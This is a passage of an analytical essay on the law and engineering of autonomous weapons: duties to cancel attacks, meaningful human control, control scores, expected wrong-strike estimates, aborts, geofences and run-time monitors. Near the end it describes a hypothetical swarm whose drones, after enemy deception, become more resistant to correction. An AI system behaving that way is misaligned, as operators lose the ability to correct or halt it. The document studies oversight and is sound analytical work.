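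The protocol's text supports this view less than one might expect, because the word "feasible" appears in the duties to verify targets and choose weapons but not in the duty to cancel an attack. However, the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law states that parties must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The 1996 mines protocol defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Under that definition, a crew with five seconds to stop a gun does not break the law by failing to do what no crew could do in that time.

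One could argue that if nobody is watching, nothing "becomes apparent", so the duty never arises. That reading would give armies a reason to remove cameras from their weapons. It also fits badly with the duty of constant care. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that its experts unanimously read this duty as continuing throughout an operation. Jensen quotes their view that it requires awareness of the situation at all times, not just during preparation. They were writing about cyber operations, but "constant" presumably means the same for a drone.

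The comparison with artillery also weakens as a weapon's flight gets longer. A shell lands soon after firing, but Harpy may attack hours after launch, when its crew's information may be badly out of date. Quéguiner writes that attackers must update their information if time has passed between planning and attack. A crew without a link to the weapon may learn that something has changed, but it cannot stop the attack.

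Suppose a weapon is sent to destroy a radar, and a bus with 30 passengers is within the blast area for one minute in every 30. A supervisor who can see the road can wait for the bus to leave, but a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can watch or recall must assume that it may strike at any moment. If the blast would kill everyone on the bus, the expected number of deaths is one (30 × 1/30). One expected death may not be excessive compared with the value of destroying the radar, but the commander must count it and ask whether a supervised weapon could have destroyed the radar without it.

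A commander is therefore excused for failing to cancel an attack when cancelling it is infeasible, but has more demanding duties before launch. This is the most convincing way to reconcile the duty to cancel with the long use of weapons that nobody can recall. A commander who knows that an attack can't be cancelled has to be surer about the decision to launch it, which is sometimes impossible.

### Weapons that cannot be stopped by design

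Infeasibility seems a weaker excuse for not cancelling an attack when the state itself made cancelling infeasible. If removing a drone's antenna also removed the duty to cancel its attacks, a state could reduce its legal duties by building a weapon that is harder to control. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, so arguably a state may not rely on a limit that its own design created.

Jensen partly supports this argument. He accepts that nobody can recall a shell, but writes that the law requires all autonomous weapons to be able to cancel or suspend an attack. He does not say that a person must do the cancelling. The weapon could act on a message from outside or on evidence from its own sensors, so a drone with no antenna might comply if its software could recognise a school bus and break off the attack.

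Quéguiner's account of precision weapons supports the opposite view. He concludes that states need not buy the most accurate weapons available, even if they can afford them, but that states that own such weapons must use them when practically possible. By analogy, a state has no duty to buy drones that it can recall. The protocol contains no rule that states forfeit an excuse because of their own design choices, and such a rule would weigh most on poorer armies. In Ukraine, designers have turned to autonomy largely because of enemy jamming, so the design is only part of the reason why nobody can cancel an attack.

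The duty to choose the least harmful feasible weapon already does much of what the argument about design is meant to do. An army that owns drones both with and without a radio link must use the ones it can recall if they would reduce harm to civilians and would work despite jamming. An army that owns only drones without a link has no such choice, so it may send them only to places where it can meet its duties before launch. The argument for also holding the state responsible for buying or designing such drones is reasonable as policy but uncertain as law.

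The argument is stronger when applied to staffing. A commander who assigns twenty drones to one person could often have sent fewer drones or added supervisors. If those precautions were feasible at the time of the attack, the commander cannot use the supervisor's lack of time to check the drones' targets as an excuse. This conclusion does not require a special rule about design.

The operators of the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia apparently could not have called it off, but the legality of the strike depends first on their decision to send it to a petrol station. The attack was unlawful from the start if the station was not a military objective. Even if it was one, for instance because it supplied military vehicles, the operators had to consider the people who might be there when the drone arrived.

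### The same gun at sea and beside a town

These views lead to similar results in some places but not in others. Imagine a warship with an automatic gun like Phalanx, whose crew has about five seconds to stop it from firing at a missile. The ship first sails on the open sea, far from civilian traffic, and then ties up beside a town.

The treaty rules are different in the open sea and beside the town. The protocol's detailed rules on attacks apply to sea warfare only if it may affect civilians on land or if the target is on land. In the open sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, in line with the separate law of naval war, and Quéguiner thinks customary law adds more detail. Beside the town, the full list of precautions applies because stray rounds and wreckage could fall on homes.

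| View of the law | Open sea without civilian traffic | Beside a town |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can meet every duty in advance | Lawful if the crew checks the area and sets narrow criteria for firing | Lawful only if criteria and blocked directions of fire protect civilian aircraft and keep the expected harm in the town from being excessive |
| The duty to cancel applies only when cancelling is feasible | Lawful, since no crew could check a missile in five seconds | The same against fast missiles; against slow drones the crew must check and be ready to cancel |
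| A state may not rely on a limit it designed | Lawful, since the missile's speed causes the shortage of time | Unlawful if the navy's own choices, such as leaving out a hold-fire control, prevented the crew from avoiding the harm |

A crew at sea cannot effectively supervise each shot, but it can supervise the area around the ship. If radar shows an airliner ten minutes away, the crew has time to stop the gun from firing until the airliner has passed. The absence of civilians matters more than being at sea. The Vincennes was at sea when it shot down Flight 655, but it was near an airport and its missiles could reach airliners.

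When the ship is beside the town, the answer depends largely on what is approaching. A slow drone may take several minutes to arrive, which gives someone time to check whether it is actually a police helicopter. A crew that leaves the gun in automatic mode during those minutes cannot claim that there was no time to check. If a missile is approaching, stopping the gun is not necessarily safer for civilians, because a missile that misses the ship may hit the town.

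The navy also chose where to put the ship. Under Article 58 of the protocol, states must avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The navy created much of the danger to the town if the ship could have used a remote anchorage, but it has a better case if the ship was there to protect the town's port from attack.

### Why the answer is stricter for police and border guards

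Human rights law protects the individual's right to life. Under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, no one "shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life". This right still applies in war, but there international humanitarian law largely determines which killings are arbitrary. Outside armed conflict, states have much less freedom to kill.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) states that force used in policing must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and that lethal force must be a last resort. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which are guidance rather than a treaty, allow officers to use firearms mainly against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only if milder means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

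In war, a soldier may generally attack enemy fighters because of who they are, even if they are not threatening anyone. A commander can therefore decide in advance to attack every tank in a valley. A police officer may shoot only because of what a particular person is doing, and only if nothing milder would work. Nobody can establish these conditions before switching on a weapon, so a decision made in advance cannot make an unsupervised weapon lawful for policing a street, as it can in war on an empty sea.

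An army could set up a fixed gun that shoots at anyone who enters a strip of land along a border. During a war, it might lawfully use the gun against enemy soldiers if it kept civilians out of the strip and spared those who surrendered. In peacetime, someone who enters the strip may be a smuggler, a refugee or a lost child. Crossing a border does not in itself threaten anyone's life, so detecting a person there does not justify shooting.

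Giving a guard a veto does not solve the problem. If the guard said nothing, the gun would still fire, even though nobody had found the person dangerous. The guard would instead have to assess each person and approve each use of lethal force. In 2016, Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, reached a similar conclusion about protests, writing that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

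The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, objects more firmly to the use of autonomous weapons at protests than to autonomous weapons in general. Its General Comment 36, from 2019, says that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. General Comment 37, from 2020, says without any such exception that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if these can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. The committee's comments carry considerable authority, but they do not bind states as the Covenant does.

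Human Rights Watch goes further than General Comment 36 and concludes that autonomous weapons would use force arbitrarily and unlawfully. It argues that they would miss cues such as tone of voice and facial expression, could not judge how much force a situation calls for, and could not calm someone down as a good officer can. People might behave differently in front of a machine, and the machine might mistake their fear for aggression. At a protest, the weapon would have to distinguish attackers from people defending themselves, and recognise that someone in a helmet or gas mask may be peaceful.

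In 2013, Schmitt had already answered similar arguments about war, objecting that Human Rights Watch asked more of machines than of people, who also misread situations, and that emotions have driven people to commit atrocities as well as restrained them. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". On this view, the test is whether the technology improves compliance with the law.

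These replies have some force in policing too. A machine could wait longer than a frightened officer, much as Alston suggested for soldiers, but it would have fewer lawful reasons to shoot because it could not claim self-defence. Human Rights Watch's case is weakest where it predicts what machines will never be able to do. AI systems can already hold fluent conversations, so it is no longer safe to assume that a machine could never talk to a suspect.

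The requirement to judge each case does not depend on such predictions. Even a very capable machine would have to establish that this person threatened someone's life and that no milder measure would work. The state would need strong evidence that the machine could do this reliably among frightened, angry or confused people. Some critics would still object. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) opposes autonomous weapons in war even if they follow the rules better than people do. That moral objection has a stronger legal basis in policing, because under General Comment 36 injustice and a lack of due process can make a killing arbitrary.

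The law is less clear on weapons that are not meant to kill. The absolute rule in General Comment 37 concerns lethal force, so it would not cover an automatic water cannon that could not kill anyone. The police would still have to show that the force was necessary and proportionate each time. Human Rights Watch also warns that the mere threat of automated force could keep people from protesting.

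The stricter rules also apply to soldiers doing police work, for example during an occupation. They also limit how many targets a supervisor can approve at once. A supervisor may be able to approve a single attack on a column of twenty tanks, but cannot give a single approval to shoot twenty people at a border fence, because the law requires a separate reason for shooting each person.

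## Can decisions made before launch replace supervision during the attack?

Decisions made before launch can replace supervision when little is likely to change between launch and impact, and when the area holds few things the weapon could mistake for a target. A commander who cannot watch every strike can still decide what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. In a town, where people come and go within minutes, such decisions reduce the danger but do not replace someone who can see the target and stop the attack.

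Since 2013, people have argued about whether setting limits before launch amounts to "meaningful human control", which requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to decide on the force it uses. The term includes the word "meaningful" because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes, merely involving a person guarantees little when machines work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

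### What counts as control

The phrase comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). Article 36 is a British campaign group that shares its name with the protocol's rule on legal review. It was responding to a British military paper which held that letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. The group wanted people to control each individual attack, which required three things:

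- the operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, and the weapon's likely effects;
- a person starts the attack by a positive action;
- the people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several objects. But it said control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration, and that setting some parameters for a mission is "clearly not sufficient". By this standard, a commander could probably send a weapon against one column of tanks without watching every hit, but could not send it to search a district for targets and attack them all afternoon.

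Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already use. They criticised the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, for wanting commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting any attack. They argued that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that states will not adopt a definition that rules out widely accepted weapons. Their own definition of meaningful human control requires an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon, enough information to ensure that the decision is lawful, and design, testing and training that make the weapon controllable. Under this definition, knowledge before launch can replace supervision afterwards. A crew that fires a missile it cannot recall may meet the definition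 if it understands how the missile will behave in those conditions, but someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more philosophical account with two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, its outcomes must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon, but tracking is hard to satisfy. For example, if a commander wants to destroy a truck because soldiers are using it, the weapon should hold its fire once refugees have taken over the truck.

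The ethicist Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, thinks this requirement is too strict. No rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and people control many things that cannot. His example is an office thermostat, which its owner controls even though it cannot adjust for an upcoming visit from a colleague who falls ill in the cold. For Wood, commanders have control if they understand a weapon well enough to foresee what it will do and set limits accordingly. He contrasts them with officers who defer to target-recommendation software and may approve every strike without really deciding anything.

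That contrast is useful, but Wood makes control very easy to achieve. He says someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but is using it negligently. If so, a reckless commander may have as much control as a careful one, and civilians depend on the commander's precautions for protection. Wood also argues that demanding control over individual attacks would effectively ban missile defences. This is less convincing against Article 36, which allowed one attack to cover several objects.

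Merel Ekelhof, whose example of an F-16 pilot bombing through cloud appeared in the previous section, questions the focus on whoever launches the weapon. Ekelhof's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018) and *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) examine how armed forces choose and attack targets in practice. Other people approve the target, estimate the harm to civilians and recommend the bombs before the pilot takes off, so Ekelhof asks whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* extends the question to the weapon's designers and to the planner who authorises its use in a particular region.

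When many people share control of a weapon, each may assume that someone else has checked, so it can easily happen that nobody exercises control. To prevent this, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, focus on the specific attack. They want users to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and to exercise their own judgement over the force. Involvement at earlier stages, they write, cannot substitute for control at the point of use. Limits that a commander sets for a particular place and time may therefore be enough, but limits that a designer programmed years earlier are not. They think that an attack on objects might need no supervision in some narrow circumstances, but that weapons aimed at people probably always need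 it.

### Scoring control

All these accounts use words such as "adequate", "sufficient" and "reasonable", which leave a commander to guess how much is enough. Two proposals from 2026 replace them with numbers.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a score that a commander would follow during a mission. It combines six measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- how closely the machine's reading of its instructions matches what the operator meant;
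- how much its behaviour changes when someone corrects it;
- how far its beliefs agree with the operator's;
- how much remains of its allowance for actions that nobody can undo;
- how recently it checked in;
- what share of a swarm still responds and behaves consistently.

The overall score is the lowest of the six. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Below 0.6, the machines may take only reversible actions, which would presumably rule out firing. Below 0.4, each action needs explicit authorisation, and below 0.2, the machines switch to a preset safe behaviour.

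Sahoo illustrates this with an imaginary mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy plants false sensor data, three drones accept it, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander orders the drones to ignore the false target, but one moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from it. The score falls to 0.58 and the restrictions begin.

The example also shows how arbitrary such numbers can be. At the start of the mission, Sahoo converts the drones' response to correction directly into a score, so 92 per cent becomes 0.92. For the disobedient drone, he instead divides its 40 per cent response by a target of 60 per cent, which gives 0.67. Without that division, the overall score would have been 0.40, on the edge of the level at which every action needs authorisation.

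The other proposal, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), concerns software rather than drones and uses a weighted sum. The weights are 0.25 each for understanding the system and predicting its actions, 0.30 for the power to override it, and 0.10 each for having time to intervene and being able to audit its decisions. The paper calls these weights illustrative and reports finding no published study that supports particular values.

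The choice between a sum and a minimum matters more than the weights. Suppose people understand a weapon perfectly, can predict it and can audit it afterwards, but have neither the power nor the time to stop it. They would get 0.6 from a weighted sum, but 0 if the score were the lowest of the five. Anyone who uses the sum is therefore assuming that good preparation can make up for missing supervision, while anyone who uses the minimum is assuming that it can't. The right assumption depends on where people send the weapon, so no formula can settle the question.

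### What a commander can fix in advance

A live score also needs a live link, and without one the commander has to rely on limits chosen before launch. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging control by time, geography and discernment, and commanders can set the first two for each mission. Together with the limits in Boulanin and colleagues' study, these give commanders five main choices.

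The commander can restrict the weapon to types of target that are nearly always military, such as tanks or radars. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Requiring a camera to confirm the target as well might help, and so might a list of markings that rule out an attack. But more requirements can also make the weapon miss real targets. For example, a tank on soft ground causes little vibration, so a weapon that required vibration would miss it. A description of an object's shape or sound also can't show whether civilians have started using the object.

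A commander who knows about the bulldozer problem can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland. The commander can also put hospitals and schools on a list of places it must not strike.

An anti-tank weapon might search farmland at night, when tanks are still in the field but farmers have gone home. It should have a time limit that switches it off before the farmers return.

The surest limit on the number of attacks is physical. For example, a drone with one small grenade can attack only once, and it cannot bring down a large building.

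Armed forces can control a weapon's surroundings. They can declare and enforce exclusion zones at sea or in the air, and on land they can put up fences and warning signs or broadcast warnings. Boulanin and colleagues note that armed forces already restrict the use of sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air defences in this way, but doubt that such measures can work reliably in populated areas.

### How many wrong strikes to expect

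A rough calculation can show how much these limits achieve. Suppose that the weapon hunts tanks and that the main danger is a civilian vehicle that resembles one. Then:

expected wrong strikes = lookalikes per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × misidentification rate

The first term is the number of lookalikes the weapon encounters per square kilometre per hour. The misidentification rate is the share of these lookalikes that it attacks. The numbers below are illustrative.

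| Mission | Lookalikes per km² per hour | Area (km²) | Hours | Misidentification rate | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Narrow search | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Narrow search at harvest time in bad weather | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.3 |

On the wide search, the weapon comes across ten lookalikes per mission and, on average, attacks one every five missions. The narrow search reduces this to one every hundred missions with the same weapon.

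This gain is partly an illusion, because the narrow search covers only a twentieth as much ground and time. An army that sends out twenty of them to do the work of one wide search should again expect 0.2 wrong strikes. Limits make the whole campaign safer only if commanders use them selectively, sending the weapon to the two square kilometres where they have good reason to expect tanks and few tractors. They then destroy more tanks for each civilian vehicle they put at risk.

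The third row shows what happens if the commander is wrong about the inputs. If there is more farm machinery on the roads and the weapon's sensors work poorly in the rain, the narrow search becomes more dangerous than the commander expected the wide one to be. The commander chooses the area and the duration, and can be fairly sure of both unless jamming sends the weapon off course. It is much harder in war to know how much machinery is on the roads and how well the sensors will work.

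Peacetime traffic counts are a poor guide to the number of lookalikes, because people flee, return, and move at odd hours to avoid the fighting. The enemy may also park tanks among tractors or disguise one as the other. The formula suits moving traffic better than parked vehicles. A bulldozer parked all day is a single lookalike however long the weapon circles, although each pass may give the software another chance to misidentify it.

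The misidentification rate has to come from tests. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent, testers would have to show the weapon about 150 lookalikes and record no misidentifications. The result would hold only for similar vehicles, weather and ground, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers did not try.

Errors can also occur together, which an average does not show. If a software fault makes the weapon attack half of the ten lookalikes on the wide search, it will make up to five wrong strikes, depending on how many warheads it carries, while a drone with a single warhead will make one. Limiting the number of attacks therefore helps most when the commander's estimate of the error rate is badly wrong, so it is valuable for a weapon that has seldom been used in combat.

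The result is a number of strikes, not deaths. A tractor may carry one person and a bus thirty, and bystanders may die even when the weapon correctly hits a tank. The commander has to estimate these harms separately and compare the total with the value of the target. The law sets no threshold for acceptable risk, but a result of 0.2 would be hard to defend if a supervised drone could do the same job at 0.01.

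### Rules for the crew

If a link to the weapon exists, the commander can combine limits with supervision. The commander must then also decide how many people will watch, what needs their approval, and when the mission must stop.

Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's staffing formula, which requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. Eight drones with one payload each would need 17 people, whereas the Ukrainian crews described earlier used three. An army that buys swarms to save personnel is unlikely to accept that ratio. Like fan-out, the formula is based on the number of machines rather than the number of decisions.

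An army could instead staff for the number of judgements it expects at the busiest moment, and keep some drones on the ground if it has too few people. Murphy and Burke's other finding is easier to adopt. They recommend giving people separate jobs, so that one watches the targets, another the surroundings and a third the machines. Adding people helps only up to a point, because a crew can become too large to coordinate well.

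The choice between approval and veto should depend on the consequences of a missed decision. Approval makes sense wherever the weapon might attack people or wherever many other objects resemble its targets. A veto is easier to justify against distinctive objects in an area with few civilians, or when an incoming missile leaves no time for approval. The rule can also change during a mission, because a drone flying to its search area needs less attention than one already searching for targets.

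If the supervisor approves everything, Boulanin and colleagues consider the system effectively an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. An army could prevent this by setting a minimum time for each review or a maximum number of approvals per person per hour.

Commanders should also decide before launch what will end the mission. Some conditions are obvious, such as reaching the time limit, leaving the area or using up the permitted attacks. Others would warn the commander that the plan rested on a mistake:

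- someone sees civilians in an area that was supposed to be empty;
- the weapon reports far more targets than intelligence led the commander to expect;
- requests arrive faster than the crew can review them;
- the link fails on a mission whose limits assumed that somebody would be watching.

If a commander expects two tanks and the weapon reports nine within ten minutes, it may well have found a farm. (How engineers can make a weapon obey such conditions is a matter for the next section.)

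Crews also need practice with machines that go wrong. Boulanin and colleagues repeat the advice of Hawley, the engineering psychologist who studied Patriot, that operators should learn by experience when to trust a machine and when to look more closely. A crew that has only seen the software succeed cannot learn this. If 2 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, a trainee would have to review about 5,000 to see 100 mistakes. Trainers should therefore plant false targets, frozen pictures and broken links in exercises without warning, and count how many the crew catches. Sahoo also suggests testing the machine by sending it small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary orders, to check that it still responds to them.

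Reviews after strikes can then test the estimate. The calculation predicts one wrong strike in 100 narrow searches. If the estimate were correct, four or more would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so a commander who finds four should ground the weapon until someone has explained them. But wrong strikes can be hard to find. Ekelhof notes that armed forces often cannot reach or see the place they have bombed, so they may check little more than whether the bomb hit. If the weapon sends back no pictures, they may not even know that, and may record a wrong strike as a success.

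### Civilians who arrive after launch

At the CCW talks in May 2025, Human Rights Watch argued that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". Whether the harm to civilians is excessive depends on who is there when the weapon strikes, and nobody can know that hours in advance. Several states disagreed. According to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025), Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before a weapon selects its target. France also stressed the earlier stages, but added that some situations would require more direct control during use, such as the ability to deactivate the weapon.

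Wood replies with the familiar comparison to artillery and adds one to anti-tank mines. He thinks a longer delay or distance calls for more precautions but does not remove control.

The number of extra precautions needed depends on how fast civilians can move. To be sure that a checked area stays empty, a commander must also check beyond its edge, out to at least the distance a civilian can travel during the mission. In half an hour, a ship at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres, and a radar can watch that much open sea. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in the same time, so on land the army would have to close the roads or watch a very large area. Even someone on foot could reach the centre of a circular two-square-kilometre search area from its edge in about ten minutes. Human Rights Watch is therefore right about most inhabited places, while Wood's reply holds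 for the open sea and for land that an army has really closed off.

Human Rights Watch also doubts that armies would use autonomous weapons only in such places. Supporters of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, used to say that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but states that owned them repeatedly used them in towns. Wood's argument assumes that armed forces act in good faith. The history of cluster munitions is a good reason not to rely on a commander's promise alone, though it does not show that limits fail when commanders respect them.

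### Missions that outlast their information

Even a commander who acts in good faith knows less and less about the area as a mission goes on. A weapon that starts a two-and-a-half-hour search at five in the morning will still be searching when people drive to work. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want strict limits on how long weapons operate. For any weapon that must operate for long periods, they also want narrower target types, smaller areas and more control over the surroundings.

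Another remedy is to let permission expire. In Sahoo's hypothetical mission, the drones check in every 15 minutes, and a drone that misses a check-in may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. A commander could use each check-in to review new images of the area and decide again whether to continue, so that no attack would be based on information more than 15 minutes old.

If a weapon may attack only while its communication link works, an enemy who jams the link also disarms the weapon, and armies have turned to autonomy largely to escape jamming. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which proposes speaking of "command" instead of "control", describes it as seemingly paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy demands for control. But armies also forgo attacks with other weapons, for instance when a pilot flies home with unused bombs because the target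 was not clear. To keep the weapon usable despite jamming, a commander can instead launch it for 15 minutes at a time, checking the area before each launch. That requires launching from nearby, which may put the crew in danger.

### Machines that affect one another

A commander may understand one weapon well and still not know what twenty of them will do together. Sahoo describes how a swarm could slip out of control. One machine behaves oddly, perhaps because an enemy has deceived it. The others treat it as a threat and become more resistant to correction, which makes them look odd too and sets off further reactions, even though each machine's response may be reasonable in isolation. This scenario is theoretical, but Horowitz and Scharre raise a related concern, that a single failure could lead an autonomous weapon to attack many wrong targets.

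Interaction between weapons also makes the calculation of wrong strikes less reliable. Twenty independent weapons on narrow searches would make an average of 0.2 wrong strikes between them, probably one at a time. If they share information, all twenty may repeat one weapon's mistake about a bus. An army can discover some of these effects by testing its own swarm, but it cannot run trials with the enemy's machines.

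The best reply is to set limits that don't depend on predicting how the machines will behave. Sahoo gives each of eight drones an allowance of 5 for irreversible actions, but limits the group's total to 25 instead of 40. A commander could similarly allow a swarm of twenty armed drones three attacks in total, after which all must return. Sending the drones to separate areas would also make it harder for one error to spread.

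To keep to a shared limit, however, the drones have to tell one another when they have attacked, and jamming can block those messages. Rather than rely on the limit, a commander who expects jamming should launch no more warheads than the mission could justify if every one hit something.

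## What safeguards can be built into the weapon?

Engineers can make a weapon keep to almost any limit on something it can measure reliably, such as its position, the time or the number of shots fired. Limits that depend on identifying what its sensors detect are much harder to enforce, and nobody has shown how to build a weapon that can reliably assess whether an attack would harm too many civilians. A commander's limits are therefore most dependable when engineers can translate them into something the weapon can measure.

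The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), already calls for limits of this kind. Measures should give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. In annotations for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Scharre pointed out that the limit on area was new and that the previous version had required measures to "ensure" such behaviour, which was stricter.

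### Approvals, aborts and lost links

A lock on the warhead protects against a supervisor who is slow or distracted. The warhead stays disarmed unless the weapon receives a coded message approving one particular target. The message should identify the target by image and position, because a simple "yes" could arrive after the weapon has switched to another target. The lock doesn't protect against a supervisor who approves everything, or against someone releasing it by accident, as the Patriot director did in 2003 when his order to make the launchers ready also let them fire. If the supervisor takes 15 seconds to decide and radio delay adds four, the lock delays each attack by 19 seconds. That delay is acceptable against a parked truck, but too long against a missile that leaves the crew 12 seconds to respond.

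Permission can also expire, to keep the weapon from acting on outdated information. A clock inside the weapon cancels the permission after, say, 30 seconds unless the supervisor renews it. Expiry doesn't delay an attack while the permission is valid, but without renewal the weapon can't attack a target that takes longer to reach. The weapon needs its own clock because an enemy who can fake satellite navigation signals can also fake the time they carry.

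An abort command helps a supervisor who notices a mistake late. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* scores the power to override a weapon at 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which had no antenna, would score 0, and a radio-controlled drone that the enemy can jam would score 0.5. An abort command does not delay an attack unless someone uses it, but it can easily come too late. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second, its picture takes two seconds to reach the supervisor, and the order takes two seconds to reach the drone. The drone covers 200 metres in those four seconds, so the supervisor must act while the picture still shows it more than 200 metres from the target, and even earlier to leave it room to turn away.

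Engineers also have to choose what the weapon does when it loses its link to the supervisor. It could carry on, circle until the signal returns, fly home, or go to an empty place and disarm. Carrying on is quickest but leaves the attack unsupervised. The alternatives let an enemy stop the attack by jamming, and a drone that circles may run out of fuel over houses. It might be sensible for the drone to hold fire at once, circle for a minute, and then fly to a preset place. It must be able to find that place without satellite navigation, which the enemy may also be jamming.

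A weapon that lands without exploding can kill someone weeks later, when nobody is supervising it. Self-neutralisation makes it harmless after a set time. Under the 1996 CCW protocol on mines, at most 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that at most one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The backup can be as simple as a battery that runs out and leaves the fuse without power. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in one mine in 100 and still meet the standard (10 per cent × 1 per cent = 0.1 per cent). Self-neutralisation does not slow an attack, but a warhead that destroys itself by exploding may injure people nearby.

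### Boundaries, caps and the supervisor's screen

Nobody can watch every weapon throughout its flight, but each weapon can compare its position with a stored boundary, and it must turn back before it gets there. A drone flying at 50 metres a second and banking at 45 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 255 metres, so it needs to start turning at least that far away. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is already unsafe, though it has not hit anything, because it is two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour.

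A boundary doesn't delay attacks inside it, although the weapon may lose a target that drives across the line. The boundary fails if the weapon is wrong about where it is. If false satellite signals make a drone calculate that it is two kilometres west of its true position, it will keep to an area two kilometres east of the one the commander chose. Engineers can reduce this risk by comparing the satellite position with the drone's motion sensors and its camera's view of the ground.

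Limiting the weapon to certain types of target spares the supervisor from having to inspect every object it detects, but this depends on the software recognising those targets correctly. The software might have to match an object in several successive images before the weapon may attack. This takes a second or two and removes some random errors, but it will not help if the software consistently mistakes bulldozers for tanks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a stricter limit, proposed by K. Eric Drexler in 1987, that would let a weapon fire only in response to an adversary's aggression. Such a weapon would have to recognise an attack, which is easy when a shell is incoming but hard when the possible attacker is a crowd at a checkpoint.

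A cap on attacks limits the damage a weapon can do before anyone notices a mistake. To keep a swarm's shared cap working despite jamming, engineers can allocate the permitted attacks among the drones before launch. For example, to limit a swarm of twenty to three attacks, they could give single-use firing codes to only three of the drones, one each. The cap then holds even if the drones can't communicate. However, the drones that find the targets may not have codes, and waiting for one that does takes time.

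Pacing protects a supervisor's attention by sending a new request only after the supervisor has dealt with the last one, and by dropping requests that have become too old. A swarm that finds twenty targets a minute will then pass up most of them. Pacing can also mislead the supervisor if the software puts the targets with the highest confidence scores first. The doubtful cases, where a person would help most, may then expire before the supervisor sees them, which is harmless only if the drones hold their fire without approval.

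Better displays can help operators see why the machine chose a target. The screen could show the image, its age, and an estimate that the object is 70 per cent likely to be a tank and 25 per cent likely to be a bulldozer, instead of an icon labelled "tank". Reading this takes several seconds, and the percentages may be wrong. Testers can check whether about 70 of every 100 objects given a 70 per cent chance of being a tank are tanks, but software that passes this test in summer may give estimates that are much too high in snow.

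### A second machine as supervisor

A machine can react in milliseconds, so it may be able to supervise another machine when a person is too slow. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*. A complicated main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, operates the vehicle. A simpler monitor checks each command and replaces any that would break a safety limit. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor only has to determine where the vehicle is, where it is heading, and whether a safe way out remains, not how the main controller works.

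The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this in the F-16 fighter. It combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain, and keeps calculating whether the aircraft could still clear the ground by rolling level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. If this escape is about to become impossible, the system takes over and performs it. As *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes, Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, so engineers can inspect its rules.

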